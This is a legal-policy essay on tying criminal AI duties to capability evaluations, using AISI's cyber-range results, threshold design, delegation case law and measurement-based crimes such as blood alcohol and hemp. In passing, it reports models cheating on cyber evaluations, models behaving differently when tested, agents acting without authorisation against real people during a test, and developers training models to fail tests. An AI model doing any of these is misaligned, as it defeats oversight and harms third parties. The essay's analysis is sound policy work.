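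Results also vary with the difficulty of the tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model had a success rate of 63% on "Easy" challenges, 30% on "Medium" ones and 39% on "Hard" ones. A 50% cut-off would put the model in different tiers depending on the set used. Because the model did better on the hard set than on the medium one, a legislature couldn't safely assume that a test labelled "Hard" would be harder to pass. On another set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once, but that is little evidence of how reliably it could solve them.

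The scoring rule can matter even when the tasks are easy and the scores are high. Suppose a model gets 95% of simple questions right on a single try, but only 80% when it has to be right on all five of five tries. With a 90% cut-off, the choice of rule would decide the model's tier.

Elicitation adds more variation. AISI has found that models succeed more often on cyber tasks when they are allowed to use more computing during a test. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may score higher than its hacking skill warrants, so someone has to decide whether to count that run. Developers also make mistakes. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several tries and keeping the best answer, though it judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models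 to be low. Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Twelve successes in twelve runs

The choice of cut-off matters less when a model is strong enough. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on the institute's hardest simulated company network so far, which has no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra would be well above a 50% cut-off on this test.

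A lawyer for OpenAI would therefore have little reason to dispute the arithmetic and would focus on the test conditions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started with network access but no login details for the company's systems, and had to recover a coded form of an administrator's password. The network had automated protection but no human defenders. AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features because they did not work well with the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

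All of these conditions made the attack easier than it would be against some real companies. But AISI also pointed out that better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results. The prosecution could therefore argue that the test understated the models' capabilities, and the defence could argue that it overstated them. Both could be right, because the prosecution's argument is about how well the testers used the models and the defence's is about how hard the target was.

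AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the "Critical" threshold. That view seems reasonable under the second part of OpenAI's definition, since the testers gave the models a goal and the models worked out how to reach it. The evidence is weaker for the first part, which refers to many real-world critical systems, because AISI used one simulated company. A careful prosecutor would rely on the second part, and the trial would probably depend on whether a network with a router error and no human defenders was "hardened".

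A spending limit could have put the two models in different tiers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's cost $429. Suppose a statute used this network, allowed $200 a run and set the cut-off at a 50% success rate. If the models had worked in the same way under that limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least 6 of its 12 runs and gone into the higher tier. GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in at most 5 of 11 and gone into the lower tier. Yet GPT-6 Astra had broken into the network in every run that finished, and a serious criminal gang could easily afford the $229 by which its median successful run exceeded the limit.

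AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. A statute has to specify whether a model is judged with or without its safeguards. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, President Biden's 2023 executive order expressly included in its main definition models that had the listed dangerous abilities, even if users received them with safeguards meant to block those abilities. This approach makes sense if the statute is meant to decide which models need safeguards, because otherwise a developer could escape the duty by pointing to the safeguards it already had.

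### A statute based on the model's real ability

A legislature could write the trigger in at least three ways. The first is to apply the duty to any model that in fact has the capability, whatever its developer knows or has measured, as the invented statute does. If the legislature specifies the tools, budget and target, the only uncertainty is whether a given model has the capability. Otherwise, it is also unclear what the statute means by the capability.

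Under this wording, a developer can't change its model's tier by choosing easy tasks or a lenient scoring rule, because the test is only evidence. But a developer that tests lightly and keeps few records leaves a prosecutor less evidence than one that tests thoroughly and records its doubts, so the statute might encourage developers to learn less about their models. To counter this, the legislature could require developers to test and to keep a copy of every version they release, which would let a regulator test the right version years later.

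The larger problem is that, without a fault element, an honest developer bears the full risk of a wrong measurement, as in the hypothetical case.

### A statute based on a prescribed score

The second approach imposes the duty when a model reaches a stated score on a named test. The developer knows its tier once the official run is over. The statute's meaning is in little doubt if it specifies the tasks, tools, number of tries and treatment of unfinished runs. A developer in the lower tier can release its model without worrying that better testers will later get a different result.

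The statute also has to specify which run counts. A model with a true success rate of 55% would score below 50 on a 100-task test about 13% of the time. If its developer could take the test five times and report the lowest score, the model's chance of staying in the lower tier would rise to about half. The legislature could close this loophole by counting only the first run, averaging all of them, or requiring an independent evaluator to run the test.

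Other kinds of gaming are harder to stop. A developer may want its model to fail the test so that the duties do not apply. It could remove the particular skills tested and leave similar ones untouched. Keeping the tasks secret would make this more difficult and improve the measurement, but the developer could no longer check its model in advance and would have less notice of whether the duties apply.

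A named test can also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and two models solved it on their first attempt. A fixed test that every new model passes no longer separates dangerous models from ordinary ones. Replacing it would require a new statute or a regulator with the power to choose another test.

### A statute based on the developer's conclusion

The third approach imposes the duty when a developer has determined, or should have determined, that its model has the capability. The first condition, unlike the second, depends on the company's own decision, so the company has excellent notice, but managers also have an obvious reason not to decide. They could keep calling the results preliminary, or write that they "cannot rule out" the capability without ever concluding that the model has it.

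The Astra case shows why the wording matters. OpenAI had determined that the model was critical by 1 September if "determined" means a firm conclusion, but by 6 August if a serious suspicion is enough. OpenAI tightened security in response to its suspicion, but if criminal duties had applied only after a firm conclusion, a less careful company would have had several weeks to carry on as before.

"Should have determined" covers a company that avoids a decision, but its meaning is less certain because a jury would have to decide what a competent developer would have concluded from the available evidence. Courts often apply such standards, but these standards depend on accepted professional practice, which AI evaluators are still developing. A developer can exploit this by hiring evaluators known for optimism. If several large companies did so, their low standard could begin to look like normal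 practice.

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 used similar wording. Its clause on efficient models covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) compared with a 2024 model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The bill's penalties were mainly civil, but it required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

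An important advantage of the clause was that a developer could apply it before training, because it depended on the performance the developer could reasonably expect from its compute. If a model performed much better than any sensible engineer had predicted, its developer could argue that the clause did not cover it. But developers would have gained by making low predictions, and a regulator would have needed details of a company's training methods to challenge those predictions.

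The clause was also unclear. It didn't specify which benchmarks to use or how close a "similar" performance had to be. No publicly known model had used more than 10^26 operations in 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that may not have existed. Such a model resembles the "ordinary case" that American judges had to imagine in *Johnson*. Because the benchmarks measured general performance, the clause could also have covered a model that was excellent at mathematics but incapable of hacking.

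A legislature could improve on this by naming an existing model and a particular skill. For example, the law might cover any model that a competent developer would expect to match GPT-5.6 Sol on a stated set of hacking tasks. A developer could then run both models on the same tasks, but before training it would still have to predict how its own model would perform.

### Duties during training

A test result can give fair notice of a duty to add safeguards before release, but not of a duty that applied while the developer was still training the model. This is a serious problem for laws meant to prevent dangerous work inside a company, including the British draft and the American bill.

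Developers can test intermediate copies of a model during training, which helps if its ability grows gradually. But the model may improve between two tests, and some abilities appear only after evaluators give the finished model the right tools. Results from earlier models are also an unreliable guide to what a new model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the two newer models solved it in every completed run. A developer relying only on the older model's score on this test would have had no sign that the next model would solve it.

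According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the company's "High" level for cybersecurity capability. Scores on one type of hacking exercise had risen from 27% for a model tested in August 2025 to 76% for another tested in November. A company can adopt this policy voluntarily and relax it when the test results come back. If a criminal statute required it, every developer of a large model would have to take heavy precautions, and the capability threshold would have little effect until training was over.

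A clearer solution is to use different triggers at different times. A compute threshold could trigger basic precautions before training starts, and a capability result could trigger stricter ones that take effect a fixed time after the test. A developer that received a bad result on Monday would then know what it had to do by Friday, and the result would not make anyone criminally liable for earlier work.

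### Whether evaluations can support criminal penalties

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay by a technology lawyer, argues that precise capability thresholds are both possible and necessary. She thinks a ban on any AI that could cause human extinction would be useless, because nobody could prove a violation until it was too late. She wants legislators to prohibit specific precursor abilities, for example autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception. If AI safety experts don't define these abilities, she expects policymakers to fall back on compute limits, which company lawyers will find ways around. She also thinks fines alone would not be enough, because companies treat them as a cost of doing business.

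Her main comparison is with nuclear arms control, where officials use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and a missile range of 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. The comparison supports her point that officials can act on warning signs before a disaster, but it is less helpful as a model for a criminal statute. International inspectors use the plutonium figure mainly to plan their work, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement. More importantly, any competent laboratory can measure the mass of plutonium, whereas evaluators have no comparable unit for deception.

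On the other side, *Legal Considerations* describes the science of designing rigorous safety evaluations as "still in its infancy". Evaluators have made a lot of progress since the 2024 bill that the paper discusses, but developers still report serious difficulties. Anthropic's July 2026 policy is probably the hardest evidence for supporters of precise thresholds to answer. If a model developer can't specify in advance which evaluations will decide its own thresholds, a legislature will struggle to do so for the whole industry.

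Testing can also be dangerous. AISI has disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A criminal statute that pushed every developer to test as aggressively as possible might cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent, unless it also set safety standards for the tests.

Both sides are partly right, because evaluations are much better in some fields than in others. A hacking test can have a definite target and a clear result, and the difference between zero successes and twelve out of twelve is hard to dismiss. A legislature could reasonably impose criminal penalties for releasing a model without safeguards after a clear result on a published hacking test. Manipulation and automated research are different because experts still disagree about what the tests should measure.

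## Thresholds and tests set outside the statute

A test of an AI model's hacking ability can go out of date within months, and legislatures rarely amend a statute that quickly. They can let a regulator, a standards body or the developer set the threshold or the test. Anyone who wants to know what is criminal then has to read both the statute and a second text, which someone outside the legislature can change.

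### Crimes completed by a regulator

American courts have accepted criminal rules set outside the statute since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Grimaud* (1911). Prosecutors charged Pierre Grimaud with grazing sheep in a California forest reserve without a permit. Congress had told the Secretary of Agriculture to make rules for the reserves and had made breaking them a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison. The permit requirement came from the Secretary's rules, not the statute. The Court held that Congress had created the crime and fixed the penalty, while the Secretary had only filled in details that varied from forest to forest. Grimaud also had fair warning, because the Secretary had issued the permit rule more than ten months before the alleged grazing.

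The U.S. Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991) is closer to the problem with AI. Makers of illegal drugs were evading bans by slightly altering the banned molecules, and officials typically needed six to twelve months to ban each new one. In 1984 Congress allowed the Attorney General to ban a drug temporarily, on 30 days' notice, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Drug Enforcement Administration used this power against a drug called Euphoria, and its agents then found a laboratory in Daniel and Lyrissa Touby's home.

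The Toubys argued that Congress must give an agency more specific guidance when its rules carry criminal penalties. The Court said its earlier cases were unclear on this, but it didn't settle the question because the drug law was specific enough either way. The law required the Attorney General to consider the pattern and extent of abuse and the risk to public health, and to find that the drug had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

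An AI regulator could use a similar power to add a dangerous ability to a list, but the notice would be less useful to developers than it was to drug makers. The Euphoria order named one molecule, and a chemist can test whether a flask contains it. If a regulator lowers a hacking threshold from 50% to 40%, developers will know the new rule, but one whose model solved 45 of 100 tasks still can't be sure whether the model exceeds the threshold.

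The Toubys could also have argued at their trial that the temporary order was invalid. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote separately that the Constitution requires this opportunity when criminal law enforces an agency's standards. English law is similar. In 1998, the House of Lords allowed a man accused of smoking on a train to argue that the railway's smoking ban was unlawful, although he lost.

### How much Congress can hand over

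Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give away its power to make laws, but it can let an agency make rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test is easy to pass. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

For a while the test looked likely to become stricter. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that left it to the Attorney General to apply sex-offender registration to people convicted before the law existed. Only four justices fully endorsed the usual test, and Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions itself.

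In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a six-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court kept the old test. The case concerned charges that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for rural and poor customers. The challengers objected that the statute defined the subsidised service as an "evolving level" for the agency to update. Justice Elena Kagan replied that a fixed definition, such as a landline in every home, would have become obsolete long ago. The agency could fund new services, but only if they met Congress's criteria. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that the majority saw less need for a stricter test because other recent doctrines already restrain agencies.

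The same reasoning could support a moving AI threshold if the statute states the threshold's purpose. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft law from an American advocacy group, would have required permits for advanced AI. According to FXStreet's *AI safety group proposes criminal liability on developers*, it would also have exposed developers to criminal as well as civil liability. The draft let a new administrator update its technical thresholds by regulation, so that they kept protecting against major security risks as training became more efficient. That purpose is probably specific enough under Consumers' Research, but that case did not involve a crime, so it did not settle the question left open in Touby.

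The administrator would normally have had to publish a proposal and consider comments before changing a threshold. *Legal Considerations* puts this process at several months to several years. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks facing AI regulation, worry that it is too slow for AI. They are probably right if the aim is to catch each new danger early. But the delay helps a developer facing prison, because the developer can read the proposed threshold and test its models before the rule takes effect.

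### When a regulator interprets the statute

An agency is in a weaker position if Congress wrote the definition and the agency only interprets it. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

*Legal Considerations* gives the example of a federal law on "small electric motors". In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that the term covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. A court hearing the case today would decide for itself which definition was better.

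Suppose a criminal statute refers to models with "dangerous cyber capabilities", and a regulator announces that this means scoring at least 50% on a named test. If Congress never authorised the regulator to set a threshold, a developer whose model scores 30% can't fully rely on that threshold, because a judge may read the statute more broadly. Loper Bright changed less here than elsewhere, since the Supreme Court had already said in 2014 that courts, not the government, interpret criminal laws. Congress can avoid the problem by expressly authorising the regulator to set the threshold. It would need to be explicit anyway, because courts require clear authorisation for rules of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher have no doubt that a licensing system for AI models would qualify.

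The power to update a threshold also has to be wide enough to replace a measure that no longer works. The final version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have let an agency replace the bill's compute figures from 2027, but not change the rest of the definition. Developers would have known exactly what could change. But if a new training method had made compute a poor guide to capability, the agency could not have switched to a test of hacking ability.

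### German beef and the British bill

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) is stricter about who decides what is criminal. Its decision *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Blankettstrafvorschrift des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes* (2016) concerned the owner of a kebab factory who had stored 60 kilograms of fresh beef without labels and another 106 kilograms with incomplete ones. A lower court had fined him €25,000. The statute carried a penalty of up to a year in prison for breaking European beef-labelling rules, but only for breaches that a federal ministry had listed in a regulation.

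The BVerfG struck down the offence even though the ministry's list was clear and a meat trader could easily have read it. It held that a ministry may specify the details of a crime but may not decide which conduct is criminal. People must be able to foresee from the statute itself when they could be criminally liable, and the statute must be more precise the heavier the penalty. In *Verfassungsmäßigkeit einer Strafnorm des Lebensmittel-, Bedarfsgegenstände- und Futtermittelgesetzbuchs* (2020), the court later upheld a food-safety offence that also relied on European rules and a ministry's regulation. In that case, the European rules had to correspond to matters that the legislature had described in the statute.

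The European Court of Human Rights is less strict. In a May 2020 advisory opinion to Armenia's Constitutional Court, connected with the prosecution of former president Robert Kocharyan, it said that a criminal law may refer to another text if people who read the two together, with legal advice if necessary, can foresee what would make them liable. It added that the reference should preferably be explicit and that the other text may not extend the crime beyond the limits set in the criminal law.

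In ControlAI's draft of the British bill, the references for the four listed precursor skills would probably meet the Strasbourg standard, because the bill itself describes the skills that the Home Secretary must put in regulations. The power to add further skills is harder to defend. A new skill only has to be one whose growth is reasonably seen as a sign that superintelligence is close, and adding it would extend an offence that carries a life sentence. Under the German approach, this would come close to letting a minister decide what is criminal.

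Parliament would have to approve each new skill, but the precautions that developers must take, and any thresholds for judging an improvement, would take effect unless Parliament objected. The same seems to be true of new "accelerants", the bill's term for goals such as automating AI research, although pursuing one intentionally can also bring a life sentence. The drafters evidently meant to require a vote on new accelerants, but one of the draft's mistaken cross-references appears to remove that requirement.

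The draft gives developers some help in understanding the rules. Before prescribing precautions, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a statement explaining which threats they address, how each is supposed to work, and why the whole set is adequate and no wider than necessary. The Home Secretary must review this statement at least every six months, so developers might have to learn new rules twice a year.

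### Tests written by a standards body

A regulator may have too few experts to design a good hacking test, so it might borrow one from a standards body. The BVerfG distinguishes between statutes that refer to a fixed edition of a test and those that refer to the current edition. With a fixed edition, such as the 2026 one, the legislature has adopted a text that it could read. With the current edition, anyone who revises the test also changes what is criminal, and German law allows such references only within narrow limits. The referenced text must also be properly published in advance, which could be awkward for standards bodies that charge for copies. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice overturned the European Commission's refusal to release several standards, mostly on toy safety, partly because the standards form part of EU law.

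In the United States, the main concern is letting private parties regulate others. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set minimum wages and maximum hours for the rest of the industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they regulated. Four years later, the Court upheld a system in which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

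The U.S. Supreme Court applied both decisions in Consumers' Research, where a private company prepared financial projections for the telephone regulator. The challengers complained that the regulator merely rubber-stamped the projections. The majority answered that it doesn't matter how often an agency agrees, as long as nothing takes effect without its approval.

A regulator could therefore adopt a hacking test proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A statute that automatically bound every developer to the Forum's latest test would be much more vulnerable, because the Forum's members could choose tasks that put a rival's model in the higher tier and their own in the lower one. Congress could avoid this by using a test from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. As Mark and Scher point out, the institute has no power to enforce its standards,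 so Congress would have to assign enforcement to another body.

### A crime written by the developer

A legislature could keep a company's duty under California's SB 53 to follow its own published safety framework, but punish violations with prison instead of a civil penalty. In one respect the company would have excellent notice, because its own staff wrote the rule and can ask each other what it means, though they could also rewrite it.

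OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework shows how thresholds set outside a statute might change. The 2023 version tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, and allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its remaining risk was "medium" or lower. The new version reduced the four risk levels to two and dropped persuasion, which the company said it would handle through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

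OpenAI may have had good reasons for these changes, but if breaking the framework had been a crime, releasing a highly persuasive model without enough safeguards could have been criminal on 14 April and lawful on 16 April, with no decision by any legislature or regulator. Manipulation is also one of the British bill's precursor skills. The clause on competitors would have added further uncertainty, because OpenAI's criminal duties could have become lighter after a rival behaved badly.

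Under SB 53, a company has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and explain it. This deadline is reasonable for a transparency law, but under a criminal statute, outsiders might not know for a month which version of the offense applied. The legislature could provide that a change takes effect only after publication and does not apply to any model whose tests have already begun.

Two companies with equally capable models could also have different duties. Suppose one company's framework requires strong safeguards at 50% on a hacking test and another's at 80%, and both models score 65%. If both companies release their models with light safeguards, only the more cautious one has committed a crime. An American court would probably allow the difference, because each company chose its own threshold. Carter Coal would be a weak basis for a challenge, since neither company makes rules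 for the other. The cautious company could raise its threshold to 80%, and its lawyers would probably advise it to do so.

They might also advise vaguer wording, because the rule of lenity could then help the company that wrote it. A company that promised safeguards for "significant" capabilities would be harder to convict than one that named a test and a score. To prevent this, a regulator could set minimum thresholds and approve each framework before it becomes binding. The regulator would then be responsible for the crime's limits, and the companies would still contribute their expertise.

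### Tests the developer cannot see

Under clause 25 of ControlAI's draft, a government inspector can require access to an AI system and have experts test it. The inspector may order the developer not to watch or record the test, except as strictly necessary for technical help, and not to keep the test's design, content or detailed results. The Home Secretary may disclose only general conclusions, and must make sure nobody can work out the test methods from them.

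Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train its model to fail the test, and it doesn't necessarily deprive anyone of fair notice. Drivers who know the speed limit don't need to know where the cameras are. In the British draft, the test results would be evidence of whether the developer had broken a published rule. But the rule's standard is a "meaningful increase" in a skill, which is much less definite than a speed limit, so developers would want to learn from the tests how officials apply it. If a statute instead made a particular score on the secret test the trigger, developers could know the number and still have little idea what it measured.

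A regulator can keep most of the benefit of secrecy and give better notice by publishing the rules of the test and a set of practice tasks. Suppose it draws 100 practice tasks and 100 secret ones at random from the same pool and sets the threshold at 50 secret tasks solved. A developer whose model solves 30 practice tasks can be fairly confident that it will stay below the threshold. A model that solves 45 has roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching it. The regulator could also release old secret tasks once it has replaced them.

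Secrecy causes a more serious problem if the case goes to trial. The draft allows prosecutors to use information from inspections, but its limit on disclosure has no exception for the courts. A defendant can't challenge a test without knowing the tasks, tools and scoring rule. The right to a fair trial would usually require the prosecution to disclose these or stop relying on the result. The draft also requires an emergency direction (an order to stop or change an activity) to state the evidence or assessment behind it. A minister who relied on a secret test could probably give only its general conclusion.

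### Models already released

If a regulator lowers a hacking threshold from 50% to 40% in July, the legality principle prevents a prosecutor from charging a developer for having released a model that scored 45% in May. It does not necessarily prevent charges for keeping the model available in August. In Samuels v. McCurdy (1925), a Georgia man wanted the return of alcohol that he had bought legally before the state banned its possession. The Supreme Court rejected his claim that the ban was retroactive, because it applied only to keeping the alcohol after the ban took effect.

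A company that runs a model on its own servers answers new requests every day, so a court could easily treat its continued service as a new act. The British draft also treats each day of a continuing illegal activity as a new offence. A company that has published its model's weights can take down its own download page, but it can't recall the copies on other people's computers, and a fair law would not punish it for failing to do so.

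Federal officials repeatedly classed bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire very rapidly, as legal, then issued a rule in 2018 that treated them as machine guns. Owners had 90 days to destroy or surrender them, or face up to ten years in prison. In Garland v. Cargill (2024), the Supreme Court held that bump stocks had never met the statute's definition of a machine gun. Owners who complied within the 90 days had therefore given up lawful property because of an official mistake. An AI company could likewise withdraw a reclassified model that a court later places in the lower tier.

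Thresholds can also rise after an alleged offence. European courts generally apply a milder criminal law if it takes effect before the final judgment, and under the Strasbourg advisory opinion they should compare the old and new laws on the facts of the case. A developer charged over a model that scored 55% might therefore benefit if the threshold rose from 50% to 60% before the trial, although prosecutors could argue that a new technical figure is not a milder criminal law. In American federal cases, a general statute normally preserves liability under the old law.

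The ban on retroactive punishment does not protect a developer when better elicitation reveals an ability that the model already had. In the hypothetical case, the law was the same on the day of release and five months later, so the developer would need a defence based on fault. If the statute instead refers to the best tools available at the time, a model can change tier without anyone altering it. For example, if a third party publishes software that raises the model's success rate from 20% to 60%, the company could be committing a crime the next day by continuing to run the model.

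A legislature could prevent this by fixing the test conditions at the time of release. If better tools later produced a more serious result, the company would have a new duty to add safeguards or withdraw the model within, for example, 30 days of learning of it. The public would be exposed to the more dangerous model for those 30 days, so a regulator would also need the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

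## Existing crimes that depend on a measurement

Drivers, hemp growers and factory owners can all break the law by exceeding a numerical limit, even if they cannot tell at the time that they are over it. American courts have heard challenges to these limits for decades and have mostly upheld them. In these cases, though, one laboratory could measure the substance and another could check the result. American drug law also has an offence that depends on what the dealer knew instead of a numerical limit, and this approach may suit AI capabilities that nobody can measure well.

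### Blood alcohol

California's first drink-driving law, passed in 1913, banned any "intoxicated person" from driving. In 1969 the legislature added a presumption that a driver with 0.10% alcohol in the blood was under the influence. Drivers could still avoid conviction by raising a doubt about whether the alcohol had affected them. So in 1981 the legislature made it a separate crime to drive with 0.10% or more, whatever the effect on the driver.

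Police arrested Richard Burg in March 1982, and a test 50 minutes later put his blood alcohol at 0.23%. He argued that the new crime of driving with a blood alcohol of 0.10% or more gave no fair notice, because nobody can feel the difference between 0.09% and 0.10%. In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), Justice Stanley Mosk described this as a claim that the law was "void for preciseness". He agreed that drivers probably can't feel the difference, but the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law.

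The judges' main reason was that due process guarantees people fair notice of the rule, but not a way to check their own compliance just before they act. They also noted that an exact figure leaves the police no discretion. If exactness itself violated the vagueness doctrine's notice requirement, a legislature could satisfy the doctrine's limit on police discretion only by failing to give fair notice.

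The judges also reasoned that anyone close to 0.10% has drunk a fair amount and knows it, and that a driver above 0.05% already risked conviction for driving under the influence. They noted that the state gave out free charts for estimating blood alcohol, and its handbook warned that a 160-pound person could reach the limit with three or four drinks in an hour. Mosk found it "difficult to sympathize" with a driver who wasn't sure whether a last sip would put them over the limit and took it anyway.

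Much of this reasoning would support a capability threshold stated as an exact score. If the cut-off is 50 of 100 hacking tasks, a developer whose model solves 45 has been warned and can add the stronger safeguards. The developer in the invented case had no such warning, because its model failed all twenty tries. It is more like a driver who doesn't know that somebody added vodka to his orange juice. The California judges said they did not need to decide when due process would let a driver show that he had not knowingly or voluntarily drunk alcohol.

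A driver can also avoid all risk by not drinking. Under a statute about releasing models, a developer can do something similar by giving every model the higher tier's safeguards, though this is expensive. The American superintelligence bill would ban models with the listed traits altogether, so these safeguards would not protect a developer, whose only safe course would be to stop building capable models.

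Burg's crime was driving with a prohibited blood alcohol level, and the later test was only evidence of that level. He could still challenge the test's accuracy and how the police had carried it out. The 50-minute delay matters because blood alcohol changes as the body absorbs and breaks down the drink. A regulator testing an AI model has an advantage because a saved copy of the model does not change over time. However, the regulator's testing tools may have improved in the meantime.

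Breath tests caused a further dispute. Officials used a standard ratio of 2,100 to 1 to convert the alcohol measured in a driver's breath into a blood figure. The true ratio varies from person to person, so drivers offered evidence that theirs was unusual. In 1989 California's legislature rewrote the crime so that a stated amount of alcohol in 210 litres of breath was enough for a conviction. The drivers in *People v. Bransford* still wanted to use their personal ratios, but the Supreme Court of California ruled against them.

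The legislature made the machine's breath alcohol reading the crime, instead of the driver's actual blood alcohol level. A legislature would make the same change if it based criminal AI duties on a model's score on a prescribed test instead of the model's real ability. This works for alcohol because breath and blood levels are closely related and drivers can do little to make the reading falsely low, but an AI developer can train a model to fail a particular test even if it has the ability being tested.

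### Hemp and the margin for laboratory error

Hemp and marijuana are the same species of plant, but American law separates them by their content of THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. A crop with no more than 0.3% THC by dry weight is hemp, and anything stronger is marijuana, a controlled substance. The grower chooses the seed and the harvest date but cannot see how much THC the crop contains.

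The *Domestic Hemp Production Program* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a trained agent other than the grower to take samples from the tops of the plants within 30 days before the expected harvest. The laboratory must use a validated method and report its measurement uncertainty, meaning the range of values that the result reasonably supports. The crop passes if that range includes 0.3% or less. In the rules' own example, a result of 0.35% with an uncertainty of 0.06 percentage points either way gives a range of 0.29% to 0.41%, so the crop passes.

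With that uncertainty, the results would fall into these bands:

| Reported THC | The crop | The grower |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.36% | Passes | No violation |
| Above 0.36% and up to 1.0% | The grower must destroy it or make it compliant, for example by removing the flowers | No negligent violation if the grower made reasonable efforts to grow hemp |
| Above 1.0% | Same | A negligent violation, which leads to a corrective plan but no prosecution |
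| Any failing result, if the grower acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly | Same | State or tribal officials report the grower to the US Attorney General and to the state's or tribe's chief law enforcement officer |

A grower with three negligent violations in five years loses the right to grow hemp for the next five. The Department of Agriculture first set the limit for negligence at 0.5% THC and raised it to 1% after two rounds of public comments, according to Cannabis Business Times.

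These rules treat the crop and the grower differently. A failing test is "conclusive evidence" against the crop, so the grower can lose a year's income over a small error in a sample. But the grower can be prosecuted only if their conduct was worse than careless. An AI statute could draw the same distinction. The regulator's result would be enough to require stronger safeguards or withdrawal of the model, but a conviction would need proof about what the developer knew or did.

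The protection is incomplete because the rules expressly leave the federal statutory definitions of hemp and marijuana unchanged. A crop that tests at 0.35% can pass even though its actual THC content may make it marijuana under the Controlled Substances Act. The European Commission's 30% tolerance for compute estimates has a similar weakness. A criminal AI statute should therefore include any margin for error in the definition of the crime.

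Copying the hemp margin would also let a developer get a more lenient result by testing a model on fewer tasks. Suppose the cut-off is 50% and a model solves 58 of 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 67%, which includes values below the cut-off, so the model would stay in the lower tier. A model that solved 14 of 20 tasks would also stay in the lower tier, because its interval would run from about 48% to 85%. The legislature would have to fix the number of tasks, or place a model in the higher tier when the interval is too wide.

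Congress has also changed the definition of hemp, and the change took longer than planned. A law passed in November 2025 keeps the 0.3% limit but applies it to total THC. The 2018 definition counted only delta-9 THC, while the new one also counts THCA, an acid in the plant that turns into THC when heated (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The rules for growers already counted THCA, so the change matters more to companies that sell finished products. Those products may contain no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container (Reed, 2026, *THC ban takes effect in days*).

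The new definition was due to take effect on 12 November 2026. In early September, President Trump signed a delay that moved most of it to 11 December, as Hasse (2026) reported in *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*. The only part that took effect in November removed products from the definition of hemp if they contain cannabinoids (the family of compounds that includes THC) that the plant cannot naturally make (Angell, 2026, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*). The rest had not taken effect by 5 December.

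The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* explains that products outside the new definition will become marijuana or controlled THC. A gummy with 5 milligrams of THC contains more than twelve times the new limit, and Reed notes that shops get no extra time to sell their stock. A bill introduced on 17 November would raise the concentration limit from 0.3% to 1%, so it may change again.

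Laboratories could test for the old limit accurately, but Congress had written it for plants, and companies then applied it to sweets. At 0.3% by weight, a 5-gram gummy can contain about 15 milligrams of THC, which is plenty to intoxicate someone. Opponents of the products called this a loophole. A hacking threshold could fail in the same way if evaluators measured a score accurately but the score had little to do with real attacks.

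### Zinc in the river

American factories that discharge waste into rivers need permits under the Clean Water Act. They test their own discharges and send the government certified reports. Allegheny Ludlum, a steelmaker in western Pennsylvania, reported more zinc than its permits allowed. The government sued it for civil penalties, so nobody faced prison. The company answered that a contaminated reagent, a chemical used in the test, had made its laboratory's zinc readings too high. It wanted to prove that some of the reported violations had never happened.

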